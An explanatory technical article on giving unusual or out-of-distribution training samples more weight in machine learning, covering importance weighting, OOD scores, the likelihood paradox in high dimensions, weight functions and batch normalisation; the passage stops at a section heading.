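# Giving unusual training samples more weight: effects on robustness and in-distribution accuracy

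## What does it mean to give unusual training samples more weight?

Sample weighting is a way of training a machine-learning model in which some training samples count for more than others. In supervised learning, the most common setting, each sample pairs an input x (a photograph, say) with the correct answer or label y (the animal in it). The model is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. A loss function ℓ turns each prediction into a penalty, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and grows as that probability falls. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training samples:

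R(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Here ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on sample i. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Kimura and Hino (2024) justify it in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* by noting that if the training samples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the data the model will later be used on, then any fixed model's average training loss is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss on that data.

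Each training step takes a batch, a small subset of the training samples, and computes the gradient of the batch's average loss, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The gradient update then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. The batch's gradient is the average of its samples' gradients, so every sample in the batch has equal weight.

Rare samples therefore have little influence. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the data, and a change to the parameters would lower the loss by 0.01 on each of the other samples while raising it by 0.5 on each rare one. The average falls by 0.0099 on one account and rises by 0.005 on the other, so the change counts as an improvement. The weighted objective alters this arithmetic by giving each sample a factor wᵢ of zero or more:

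R_w(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Each sample's weight wᵢ multiplies its loss and therefore its gradient. If all weights are 1, the formula reduces to ERM. If the rare group has a weight of 10, the change in the example adds 0.05 to the weighted loss and subtracts only 0.0099, so training moves away from it. Giving unusual samples more weight means making wᵢ increase with a score for how different a sample is from the rest, or how badly the model predicts it.

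### The importance-weighting identity

The classical theory of weights starts from a known destination. Let p be the density of the training data and q the density of the target, the data on which the model should do well. If w(x, y) = q(x, y)/p(x, y), the training density cancels:

Σ p(x, y) · [q(x, y)/p(x, y)] · ℓ(x, y) = Σ q(x, y) · ℓ(x, y)

For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. The left side is the expected weighted loss on the training distribution, and the right side is the expected plain loss on the target. Suppose 90% of the training photographs show daylight scenes and 10% show night scenes, while the target has half of each. The weights are 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, for day and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night. A model with a loss of 0.2 by day and 1.0 by night has an average training loss of 0.28 without the weights and 0.6 with them, which equals its average loss on the target.

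Importance weighting is the general name for this correction, and modern systems still use it. For example, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies it to reward models, which score a language model's answers.

The identity holds only if the training density is above zero wherever the target density is above zero (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*). The target must lie within the support of the training data, the region where samples can occur, because there are no samples to weight outside that region.

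An earlier paper by much the same group, *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), covers the case where this condition fails. They prove that if part of the target lies outside the training support and the loss is always positive, the weighted training loss is strictly lower than the true target loss for every model, because it leaves out that part. In their example, four squares form a two-by-two grid, and each holds points of a single class. Training data come only from the two squares on the left, one class above and the other below, while the target covers all four. Every training point has the same ideal weight, 1/2, so weighting only halves the ERM objective, and the outcome depends entirely on how the model extrapolates. If the squares on the right repeat the pattern on the left, a straight boundary extends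 across and the model does well. If they reverse it, accuracy on the target is 0.5, no better than guessing.

Even within the support, the identity holds only in expectation, and an average over a finite training set can be far from the expected value. *Mandoline* (2021), a paper on evaluating models under distribution shift, includes a synthetic experiment in which the training and target data barely overlap. The few training samples in the overlap receive very high weights, so the weighted average depends mostly on them.

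Importance weighting needs some knowledge of the target distribution, typically a small validation set from it, to estimate q/p. Weights that grow with unusualness are usually chosen without such a set, but they still imply a target. Any non-negative weights w with a finite, non-zero mean correspond to the density proportional to w · p, which describes a population where the up-weighted samples are more common than they were in training. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, choose their target explicitly. As a precaution against test data of unknown composition, they aim for the uniform distribution over the inputs, which calls for weights proportional to 1/p(x). The importance-weighting identity then holds for that target, and how much the weights help on real test data depends on how closely the data's distribution resembles it.

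### "Out-of-distribution" samples in a training set

Papers on these methods often use the term "out-of-distribution training samples". It can mean either samples from sparse regions of the training distribution, such as the night photographs above, or samples mixed in from a second source. The term sounds contradictory because the training distribution is, by definition, the distribution the training samples came from.

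De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, study training sets that mix samples from a target distribution with foreign samples from another. ERM weights all the samples equally. In a simple problem with two bell-shaped classes on a line, 100 target samples and a foreign source shifted by 1.6 units, the target error falls as foreign samples are added, reaches its lowest point at 28 of them, and then rises. The first foreign samples make the estimated boundary between the classes less variable, but larger numbers move it away from the correct position. De Silva and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks trained to tell birds from cats, with rotated copies of the images as the foreign source. When they knew which samples were foreign, a suitable weighting of the two sources made the target error fall steadily as more foreign samples were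 added.

The two readings can require opposite weights. Samples from the thin region should get a weight above 1 if that region makes up more of the target than of the training data. If a foreign source is absent from the target, the ideal importance weight for its samples is zero, and any benefit from keeping them comes from reducing variance. A score that measures only how unusual a sample is can't distinguish these cases.

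### Which shifts weights can address

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays fixed. For example, night photographs may become more frequent, but a fox photographed at night is still labelled "fox". Since p(y | x) is the same in the training and target distributions, the ratio of joint densities reduces to q(x)/p(x), and the weights can be computed without target labels. Weighting can correct covariate shift in principle, as long as the support condition holds.

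Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups that are all present in training. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, describes the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, regions or demographic groups. If only the domains' proportions change, weighting can also correct for this shift, and the ideal weight for a sample is its domain's share of the target divided by its domain's share of the training set.

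The ratio is undefined when the target contains a domain absent from training, such as a new hospital, because the training share is zero. Koh and colleagues call this problem domain generalisation. Reweighting images from the old hospitals cannot replace a sample from the new one, though it may happen to favour features that also work there.

Experimental results fit this division fairly well. Koh and colleagues tested group distributionally robust optimisation, which puts extra weight on whichever known group currently has the highest loss. It raised worst-group performance from 56.0% to 70.0% on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments and their only pure case of subpopulation shift. It scored below ERM on the other nine datasets, which all involve unseen domains, although in some cases the gap was smaller than the variation between runs.

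Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets and sorted the results by type of shift. Rebalancing the data for the last part of the network, the classifier, changed accuracy on the worst group as follows:

| Type of shift | Change against ERM (points) |
|---|---|
| An attribute goes with a label in training but not in testing | +8.1 |
| Some labels are rare in training | +11.9 |
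| Some attributes are rare in training | 0.0 |
| Some attributes are absent from training | −0.4 |

The last row is what we would expect from the support condition. The third row fits less well, since rare attributes do lie inside the support. A likely reason is that weights can only correct an imbalance they track, and Yang and colleagues report their main results for the case where the attributes are not recorded and the rebalancing uses labels instead.

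Whether a domain counts as rare or absent also depends on how the data are described. In iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs within *WILDS*, the test images come from cameras that contributed nothing to training, and Koh and colleagues classify it as domain generalisation. Loukas and colleagues fitted a density to a network's internal representation of the same images, found that training and test images occupy largely the same region, and treat the problem as covariate shift. The model receives only the images, and a new camera can produce images similar to those in the training set. For PovertyMap, where the test set contains satellite images from countries outside the training set, Loukas and colleagues found that a large fraction of the test images fell outside the region occupied by the training images.

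### Resampling and outlier exposure

Resampling draws a rare sample more often, for example five times as often, instead of multiplying its loss by five. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, show that the two methods have the same expected loss and gradient, but that the gradients vary differently around that expectation. A rare sample contributes many moderate updates under resampling, but only a few very large ones under weighting.

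In An and colleagues' toy example, the population splits 40/60 between two groups but the training data split 90/10, so each sample from the second group carries a weight of 6. The loss has two valleys, and the better one belongs to the second group. An and colleagues derive the factor by which the expected squared distance from the bottom of a valley is multiplied at each step. At a learning rate (step size) of 0.5, this factor is 0.55 for resampling in the better valley, so the model settles there. For weighting it is 1.30, and in their simulation the weighted run soon jumped to the worse valley. The example has a single parameter and a large step, and smaller steps ease this instability. It is still a reason to check whether results for resampling also hold for weighting, and vice versa.

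Outlier exposure sounds similar but has a different aim. Weighting an unusual sample keeps its label and trains the model to predict it correctly, whereas outlier exposure uses a second dataset of foreign inputs, without labels, and trains the model to give no definite answer on them. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) does this by adding a term to the loss that pushes the model's output on these inputs towards equal probability for every class. For a classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, this reduced the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged as outliers from 34.9% to 9.5% when the detector caught 95% of the outliers.

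### Measures of success

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct predictions on new data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share on data from a different distribution. The difference between them is a natural measure of how much a shift lowers accuracy, but it can mislead because the two test sets may differ in difficulty. Koh and colleagues give an example in which a model trained on images of cells is tested on images from new laboratory batches. The model scored 35.9% on held-out images from its training batches and 29.9% on images from the new batches, a gap of 6 points. When they included some images from the new batches in the training set without changing its size, accuracy on those batches rose to 39.8%, so the shift had lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

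*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that, when comparing methods, a higher out-of-distribution (OOD) score may only reflect a model that is better everywhere. Showing that weighting improves robustness therefore requires both OOD and in-distribution scores.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the predefined group where the model is least accurate. It exposes failures that an average hides. On CivilComments, for example, ERM reached 92.2% on average but 56.0% on the worst group. However, worst-group accuracy can miss problems with precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. Yang and colleagues found on representative datasets that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. A model can do better on a rare class partly by predicting it too often.

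Macro F1 partly accounts for this. For each class, it combines precision with recall, the share of the class's members that the model finds, as 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). It then averages over the classes with equal weight, however few samples a class has. On iWildCam, which has 182 species, ERM's drop from familiar to new cameras is much larger in macro F1 than in average accuracy. Loukas and colleagues list its average accuracy as 75.7% on familiar cameras and 71.6% on new ones, and its macro F1 as 47.0 and 31.0.

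## What does an out-of-distribution score say about a training sample?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how much a sample differs from most of the training data. Most OOD scores come from research on detecting unusual inputs to a trained model. Weighting methods apply the same formulas to the training samples. They also use confidence scores, which are computed from the model's output and measure how confident the prediction is or how much probability the model gives the correct label. In the formulas below, a higher value always means a more unusual or more difficult sample.

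### The main scores

The most direct score is the negative log-density, −log p̂(x), where p̂ is an estimate of the training density. The estimate often uses an embedding z, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from x in one of its inner layers. A kernel estimate places a small bump K on each training embedding and averages the bumps:

p̂(z) = (1/n) · Σᵢ K(z − zᵢ)

For a training sample, the sum should leave out the sample's own bump, which would otherwise make even an isolated point look fairly typical.

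A normalising flow is an invertible neural network f that maps the data to a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. Its log-density is

log p̂(x) = log N(f(x); 0, I) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the Gaussian log-density at the mapped point, and the second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space there. Loukas and colleagues fit a flow to embeddings, optionally making the density depend on the label.

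Distance scores need no density. The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the mean embedding of class c and Σ is the covariance of the embeddings, so a deviation counts for less in directions where embeddings vary a lot. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from z to its k-th closest training embedding. Both scores have problems in high dimensions. *CORE* (2026) lists covariance collapse for the Mahalanobis score and "hubness" for the nearest-neighbour score. Hubness means that a few points become neighbours of many others, which makes out-of-distribution inputs look close to the training data.

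Confidence scores are computed from the logits a_c(x), the classifier's raw outputs for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, p(c | x) = exp a_c / Σⱼ exp aⱼ. One common score is 1 − max_c p(c | x), based on the maximum softmax probability. Another is the energy, −log Σ_c exp a_c(x), which also depends on the overall size of the logits. For example, logits of (2, 0) and (12, 10) give identical probabilities but energies of about −2.1 and −12.1. The loss, −log p(y | x), uses only the probability of the recorded label y.

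Variance of gradients follows a sample through training. Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, save K copies of the model along the way. For each copy they compute Sₜ, the gradient of the true or predicted class's logit with respect to every pixel, and for each pixel they take

√[(1/K) · Σₜ (Sₜ − μ)²]

where μ is the pixel's mean gradient. This is strictly a standard deviation, despite the name. They average it over the pixels and then standardise the result within each class.

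| Score | Uses the sample's label? | Changes during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-density | Only if the density depends on the label | Only if the embeddings change |
| Mahalanobis distance | Only to estimate the class means | Only if the embeddings change |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | No | Only if the embeddings change |
| Maximum softmax probability, energy | No | Yes |
| Loss | Yes | Yes |
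| Variance of gradients | Optional | Yes |

### Four kinds of unlikely sample

A high score can have several causes. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, distinguish mislabelled samples, samples from outside the support of the main distribution, and atypical samples, which are rare but inside it. They suggest filtering out the samples from outside the support, but perhaps collecting more of the atypical ones. Their scheme has no separate category for intrinsically ambiguous inputs. For weighting, it is useful to separate four kinds of sample: rare but learnable, intrinsically ambiguous, mislabelled or corrupted, and irrelevant to any likely test set.

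Suppose a classifier for five animals (fox, dog, cat, badger and hare) assigns a probability of 0.2 to the recorded label of each of four training images. All four images have the same loss, −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61. The other entries show how the images might differ.

| Image | Recorded label | Highest probability | Density of embedding | Would more such samples help predict the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
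| Fox at night | Fox | 0.50 (dog) | Low | Yes |
| Blur that could be any of the five | Dog | 0.20 (all) | Ordinary | No |
| Dog in daylight | Cat | 0.78 (dog) | High | No, if the errors are random |
| Scanned invoice | Hare | 0.50 (badger) | Low | Yes, if all invoices have that label |

The loss doesn't distinguish between the four samples. The maximum softmax probability ranks the blur as the most unusual and the mislabelled dog as the most ordinary. Density separates the night fox and the invoice from the other two. Together, the three scores identify the blur and the mislabelled dog, which has a high loss, a typical embedding and a confident prediction of another class, but they don't separate the night fox from the invoice. The invoice may lie further from the other images, but distance doesn't show whether the target contains images like it.

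*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) shows a similar pattern with real networks. The networks were trained on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary handwritten digits with digits that have several plausible labels, and pictures of clothing served as out-of-distribution inputs. The entropy of the softmax output, which is high when probability is spread over many classes, separated clear digits from ambiguous ones but took arbitrary values on clothing. The density of the embeddings separated clothing from digits but not clear digits from ambiguous ones. In two older architectures, however, the densities of clothing and digits overlapped, a failure known as feature collapse.

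Confidence scores also do a poor job of separating ambiguous images from foreign ones in larger datasets. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested these scores on ImageNet photographs that show objects from more than one of the dataset's 1,000 classes. The scores separated these photographs from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random foreign input as more unusual than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. Distance scores fail in other cases. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, because the network had not needed features that separate dogs from cats.

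Seedat and colleagues compared 13 scores on eight types of difficulty that they had introduced into datasets. Random label errors and unrelated images were much easier to find than plausible label errors and atypical views. Scores that follow the model's confidence over training did best overall, while distance-based scores were mainly suited to changes in the inputs. These results assume that someone knows which type to look for. Seedat and colleagues point out that the scores can't be used to determine which types of difficulty a dataset contains.

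A weight that depends only on one out-of-distribution score has to treat some quite different samples alike, and a better score of the same form would not remove this limit. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) found that standard scores separated CIFAR-10 images well from several sets of foreign or altered images, but that those sets' scores overlapped heavily with each other's. They also prove that different distributions can produce exactly the same distribution of scores unless the score nearly determines the input.

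### Rare samples and hard samples

The last column of the animal table reflects the standard distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and falls when similar samples are added to the training set. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and adding similar samples does not reduce it. *GradTail* (Chen, Casser and colleagues, 2022) calls samples with high epistemic uncertainty "rare" and those with high aleatoric uncertainty "hard"; extra weight is meant for the rare ones.

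An ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task, gives one way to measure the two:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement between the models

The average entropy of the models' individual predictions estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between the models estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two models each give "fox" and "dog" a probability of 0.5. Their average prediction has an entropy of log 2, all of it aleatoric. If one model is instead certain of "fox" and the other of "dog", the entropy is all epistemic, but the average prediction is the same and so can't distinguish the two cases.

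Mukhoti and colleagues replace the disagreement with embedding density, which takes less compute. When they trained on increasingly large subsets of Dirty-MNIST, the density rose while the softmax entropy stayed roughly constant, as expected if density tracks the reducible part of the uncertainty.

GradTail instead compares a sample's gradient g with the average gradient ḡ. A small step of size λ along −ḡ lowers the sample's loss by about λ · (g · ḡ). If g · ḡ is positive, ordinary training already helps the sample. If it is strongly negative, training that helps the average sample raises this sample's loss, and GradTail treats the sample as hard. Samples with a product near zero count as rare, since the model can learn them without undoing what it has learned elsewhere. The score depends on the label and changes as the model learns.

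Chen and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 points from a common class and 400 from an uncommon one. The "rare" points came from both classes and lay around the ideal boundary between them, while most of the uncommon class came out as "hard". This last result is a reason for caution, because the labels at the centre of the uncommon cluster are mostly predictable. The stated distributions imply about ten uncommon points there for every common one. Because the common class dominates the average gradient, a negative product may reflect conflict with the majority rather than noise.

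The distinction also depends on whether one holds the measured features and the type of model fixed. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring more features of each sample can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. In the animal example, a sharper camera might resolve the blur. *Position* (2025) points out that a better type of model would remove error caused by too simple a model, so some definitions count that error as reducible, while others count it as irreducible.

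*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) questions whether "epistemic" uncertainty means "reducible" uncertainty. In its example, an unknown quantity has two possible values, and the training data carry no information about it, however many samples there are. A single observation from a different source would reveal the value. The paper therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more samples from the same source can remove from uncertainty that only a different source can remove. Weighting training samples adds no data, so it cannot remove the second kind.

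### Why density can mislead in high dimensions

Estimated density is an intuitive measure of rarity that can rank samples in the wrong order. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained flows and other generative models on CIFAR-10, a set of images of animals and vehicles. The models assigned a higher likelihood, or estimated density, to photographs of house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. The same happened with several other pairs of datasets.

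*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.026 for a recent flow on this task, meaning the flow gave the house number the higher density in about 97% of pairs. With the datasets reversed, the AUROC was 0.997.

They explain the asymmetry with an identity from earlier work. Let P be the training distribution, Q the foreign one and p̂ the flow's density. Then

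E_P[log p̂] − E_Q[log p̂] = KL(Q‖p̂) − KL(P‖p̂) + H(Q) − H(P)

The entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is, and the KL divergence measures how poorly p̂ fits a distribution. The left side should be positive for training samples to look more typical. Even when p̂ fits P perfectly, the left side is negative if H(P) exceeds H(Q) by more than KL(Q‖P).

Suppose the training data follow a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and the foreign data have the same centre but half the standard deviation. Under the true training density, the average log-density of the foreign samples is 0.375d higher than that of the training samples. In one dimension, this gap is smaller than the ordinary variation between training samples, which has a standard deviation of about 0.7. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is 1,152 and the standard deviation is only about 39. Almost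 every foreign sample then looks more typical by this measure than almost every training sample. Density is highest at the centre, but the region around it has so little volume that training samples almost never fall there.

For images, the spread in scores is related to visual complexity. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) found evidence in five flow architectures that simpler images are in high-density regions. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) showed that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels correlate, which carries little information about what the image shows. Giving more weight to images with low density in pixel space would therefore tend to favour cluttered images over plain ones, whatever their subject.

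Kim and Yoon tested the entropy explanation by adding faint random noise to the house-number images, which brought the AUROC close to 1. They then replaced every image with pure noise, using stronger noise for images less similar to the training set, and the AUROC was still 0.994. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the similarity measure they used to set the noise level scored 0.995 by itself.

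The problem is much less common in data with fewer dimensions. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets, and its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one. But dimension is only part of the explanation. When they reduced images from CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, from 1,024 components to 30, the AUROC against house numbers rose from 0.084 to 0.349, which is still worse than guessing. They also point to the weaker correlations between the columns of a table as another reason.

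Fitting densities to embeddings also helps, which supports this common practice. However, Kim and colleagues' results on image and text embeddings ranged from 0.953 for a CIFAR-10 task to 0.501 for film reviews. Embeddings avoid the worst reversals, but the density may still contain little information about what is unusual.

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The probability that x is foreign depends on the ratio p(x | foreign)/p(x), which p(x) alone doesn't determine. In one of their tests, a density model of ImageNet embeddings got steadily better at detecting foreign images as they made it fit the training data worse.

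Unlike the ratio, density also depends on the coordinates. Suppose the animals in a dataset have lengths spread evenly between 1 and 100 centimetres. Weights of 1/p are then the same for every length. If the dataset records the logarithm of length instead, the same formula gives a 2-centimetre animal 40 times the weight of an 80-centimetre one. The uniform target that Loukas and colleagues aim for is therefore uniform only in a chosen embedding.

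### How training changes a score

The meaning of a score computed from a model can change during training. Agarwal and colleagues scored images by the variance of their gradients, first over the first three epochs (passes through the data) and again over the last three. Early on, images with high scores had lower error rates than the others, because the updates came mainly from easy images. By the end, high scores went with high error rates. Giving high-scoring samples more weight from the start would therefore favour easy samples at first.

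In another test, they shuffled 20% of the training labels and trained the network until it fitted every label. The average score of the samples with shuffled labels still differed from that of the rest (p < 0.001). The score therefore retains some information about which labels were shuffled even at zero training error, although a difference in averages doesn't show how reliably it identifies individual samples.

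The training recipe also affects how well detectors work. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet models that shared the ResNet-50 architecture but were trained differently. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the standard recipe, and then declined slightly. Techniques that raise accuracy further, such as blending training images, can compress the embeddings and narrow the range of the largest logits, which increases the overlap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

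The type of foreign data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of model and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. A score that works well on one model may therefore do poorly on another with the same architecture and training images.

Krumpl and colleagues also checked whether the detectors were just flagging images that the model misclassified. The table gives the AUROC for three of the detectors. GRAM uses statistics of the activations in many layers.

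| Score | Correctly classified against foreign | Misclassified against foreign | Correctly classified against misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

The three scores measure different things, although they look interchangeable in the first column. Weights based on the maximum softmax probability would go largely to images that are hard for the model to classify, whereas GRAM does not show which familiar images the model gets wrong. For models with heavily modified training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or activation statistics, which were generally more stable. However, they tested all of these scores on new images, and the ranking could differ on training images the network has already fitted.

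## How does a score become a weight, and what does normalising within a batch do?

A weight function converts an out-of-distribution (OOD) score into a sample weight, and its shape determines how much of the training signal comes from the most unusual samples. The scale of the score is arbitrary. Negative log-densities can reach the hundreds, while most losses stay below 5.

### Weight functions

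For a density score, the usual choice is the inverse density with an exponent τ:

w(x) = 1/p̂(x)^τ

With τ = 0 every weight is 1, which is ERM. With τ = 1 the weights are meant to make the weighted training distribution uniform. If one sample's density is 100 times lower than another's, its weight is 100 times higher at τ = 1 but only 10 times higher at τ = 0.5. Loukas and colleagues use τ = 1 and cap the weights at β, which gives min(1/p̂(x)^τ, β). They set β at the 0.99 quantile, so roughly the rarest 1% of samples have the same weight.

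Some methods use a simpler stand-in for the density. *Feature-Space Planes Searcher* (2025), a method for adapting a classifier to new data, sets

wᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ exp(5 · S(xᵢ, xⱼ))

where S is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Samples in crowded regions have a large sum and therefore a small weight.

*A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation* (2026) estimates the density of the losses and gives more weight to samples whose loss is improbable. This is meant to emphasise large errors, but an exceptionally small loss is also improbable, so the weights don't always increase with difficulty.

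The remaining functions use p_y, the probability that the model gives the recorded label, or the loss ℓ = −log p_y. Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use an exponential with a clipping level c:

w = exp(s · min(ℓ, c)), with s = 1/(c + 1)

The exponent never reaches 1, so the weights stay between 1 and e ≈ 2.72. Without clipping, the formula equals 1/p_y^s, which has the same form as the inverse density but uses the model's probability instead of the data's density. Kumar and colleagues derive the exponential from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains against the worst distribution in a specified set around the training data. Defining that set differently leads to the weights ℓ + c and 1/(c − ℓ).

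The focal loss (Lin et al., 2017) multiplies each sample's loss by (1 − p_y)^γ. Other methods flag a set of samples, such as those a first model misclassified, and give each the same fixed multiplier.

The table gives each function's weights relative to the weight of an easy sample with p_y = 0.9.

| Weight function | p_y = 0.5 | p_y = 0.1 | p_y = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(ℓ/2) | 1.3 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
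| exp(min(ℓ, 1)/2) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| ℓ + 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 1/(5 − ℓ) | 1.1 | 1.8 | 12.4 |
| Focal, (1 − p_y)² | 25 | 81 | 98 |
| 5 if p_y < 0.5, otherwise 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The focal factor never exceeds 1, but it favours hard samples most strongly because it shrinks the weights of easy ones almost to zero. The clipped exponential gives moderately hard and very hard samples nearly the same weight. Two methods that both "up-weight hard samples" can therefore differ by a factor of about 60 in how strongly they do it.

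### One training step

For a batch of B samples, a weighted update has six steps:

1. Compute each sample's loss ℓᵢ and score. Scores from a fixed density model need computing only once, before training.
2. Transform each score into a raw weight wᵢ with one of the functions above.
3. Clip weights above a cap β.
4. Divide each weight by the batch mean: w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / [(1/B) · Σⱼ wⱼ].
5. Stop the gradient through the weights, so that the next step treats them as constants.
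6. Update the parameters with step size η: θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · Σᵢ w̃ᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ).

Methods differ in which steps they include. Kumar and colleagues skip the fourth and divide only by the batch size.

The fifth step, stopping the gradient through the weight, matters whenever the score depends on the model. If the gradient could pass through a weight computed from the current embeddings, training could lower the objective by making an unusual sample look ordinary, without improving the prediction of its label. The focal loss deliberately lets the gradient through. At p_y = 0.5 and γ = 2, this multiplies the sample's ordinary gradient by about 0.60, compared with 0.25 for a constant weight. Stopping the gradient in the focal loss therefore changes the strength of the method as well as its stability.

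### What normalisation buys

Without normalisation, the size of an update depends on how many highly weighted samples the batch contains. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026), an extreme case, trains language models for best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N answers and keeps the best. An answer's raw weight is N · P^(N−1), where P is the share of answers that rank below it. For N = 8, this is 3.8 at P = 0.9 but only 0.06 at P = 0.5. With raw weights, a batch of mediocre answers would hardly change the model, so the method divides the weights by their batch mean, which keeps the typical size of the gradient the same from batch to batch. It then treats the weights as constants when computing the gradient.

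Normalisation also removes any constant factor in the weights. This is useful for densities, which depend on the units of the data and can be too small for a computer to represent. With the score sᵢ = −log p̂(xᵢ), the normalised weight becomes

w̃ᵢ = B · exp(τ sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τ sⱼ)

which is a softmax over the batch, multiplied by B. Only differences between the scores matter.

### Two batches of four

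A small example shows the drawback of per-batch normalisation. Batch A contains three ordinary samples with a raw weight of 1 and one rare sample with a raw weight of 5. Batch B contains four ordinary samples.

| | Batch A | Batch B | Rare weight / average ordinary weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Each batch normalised to mean 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.2 |
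| Both batches normalised together | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 3.33 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 5 |

Within batch A, the rare sample still has 5 times the weight of an ordinary one. But the ordinary samples in batch B keep their full weight, so across both batches the rare sample has only about 3.2 times the average ordinary weight. If batch A had contained two rare samples, each would have had only 2.1 times that average.

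In a batch of B samples, a single rare sample with raw weight r among ordinary samples of weight 1 has a normalised weight of B · r/(B − 1 + r). This never exceeds B, however large r is, so normalisation acts as a cap in small batches. For r = 5 and a batch of 256, the normalised weight is 4.9, close to the intended 5.

With a batch size of 1, each weight is divided by itself and the method becomes ERM. *On importance-weighted autoencoders* (2019) notes the same fact for a related estimator. It also happens in the machine-learning library PyTorch, where the standard classification loss takes the weighted mean over the batch by default, according to its documentation. In *Weird Behavior in CrossEntropyLoss*, a thread on the library's forum, a user gave a class a weight of 0.60 and got back the unweighted loss for a batch of one. In another thread, *Question about weight in CrossEntropyLoss*,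 a user who wants to balance a whole dataset asks why the normalisation isn't global. The problem can also go unnoticed when a program splits a large batch across several devices and normalises on each one separately.

Effective sample size measures how much the weights concentrate on a few samples:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is 8²/28 ≈ 2.3 out of 4 for batch A, and 4 for batch B. If the samples' gradients are independent and equally variable, the weighted average of batch A varies as much as a plain average of 2.3 samples. Normalisation doesn't change the effective sample size, because it multiplies all the weights in a batch by the same factor. It stabilises the average step size, but the step's direction remains as noisy as before.

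### Bias and batch composition

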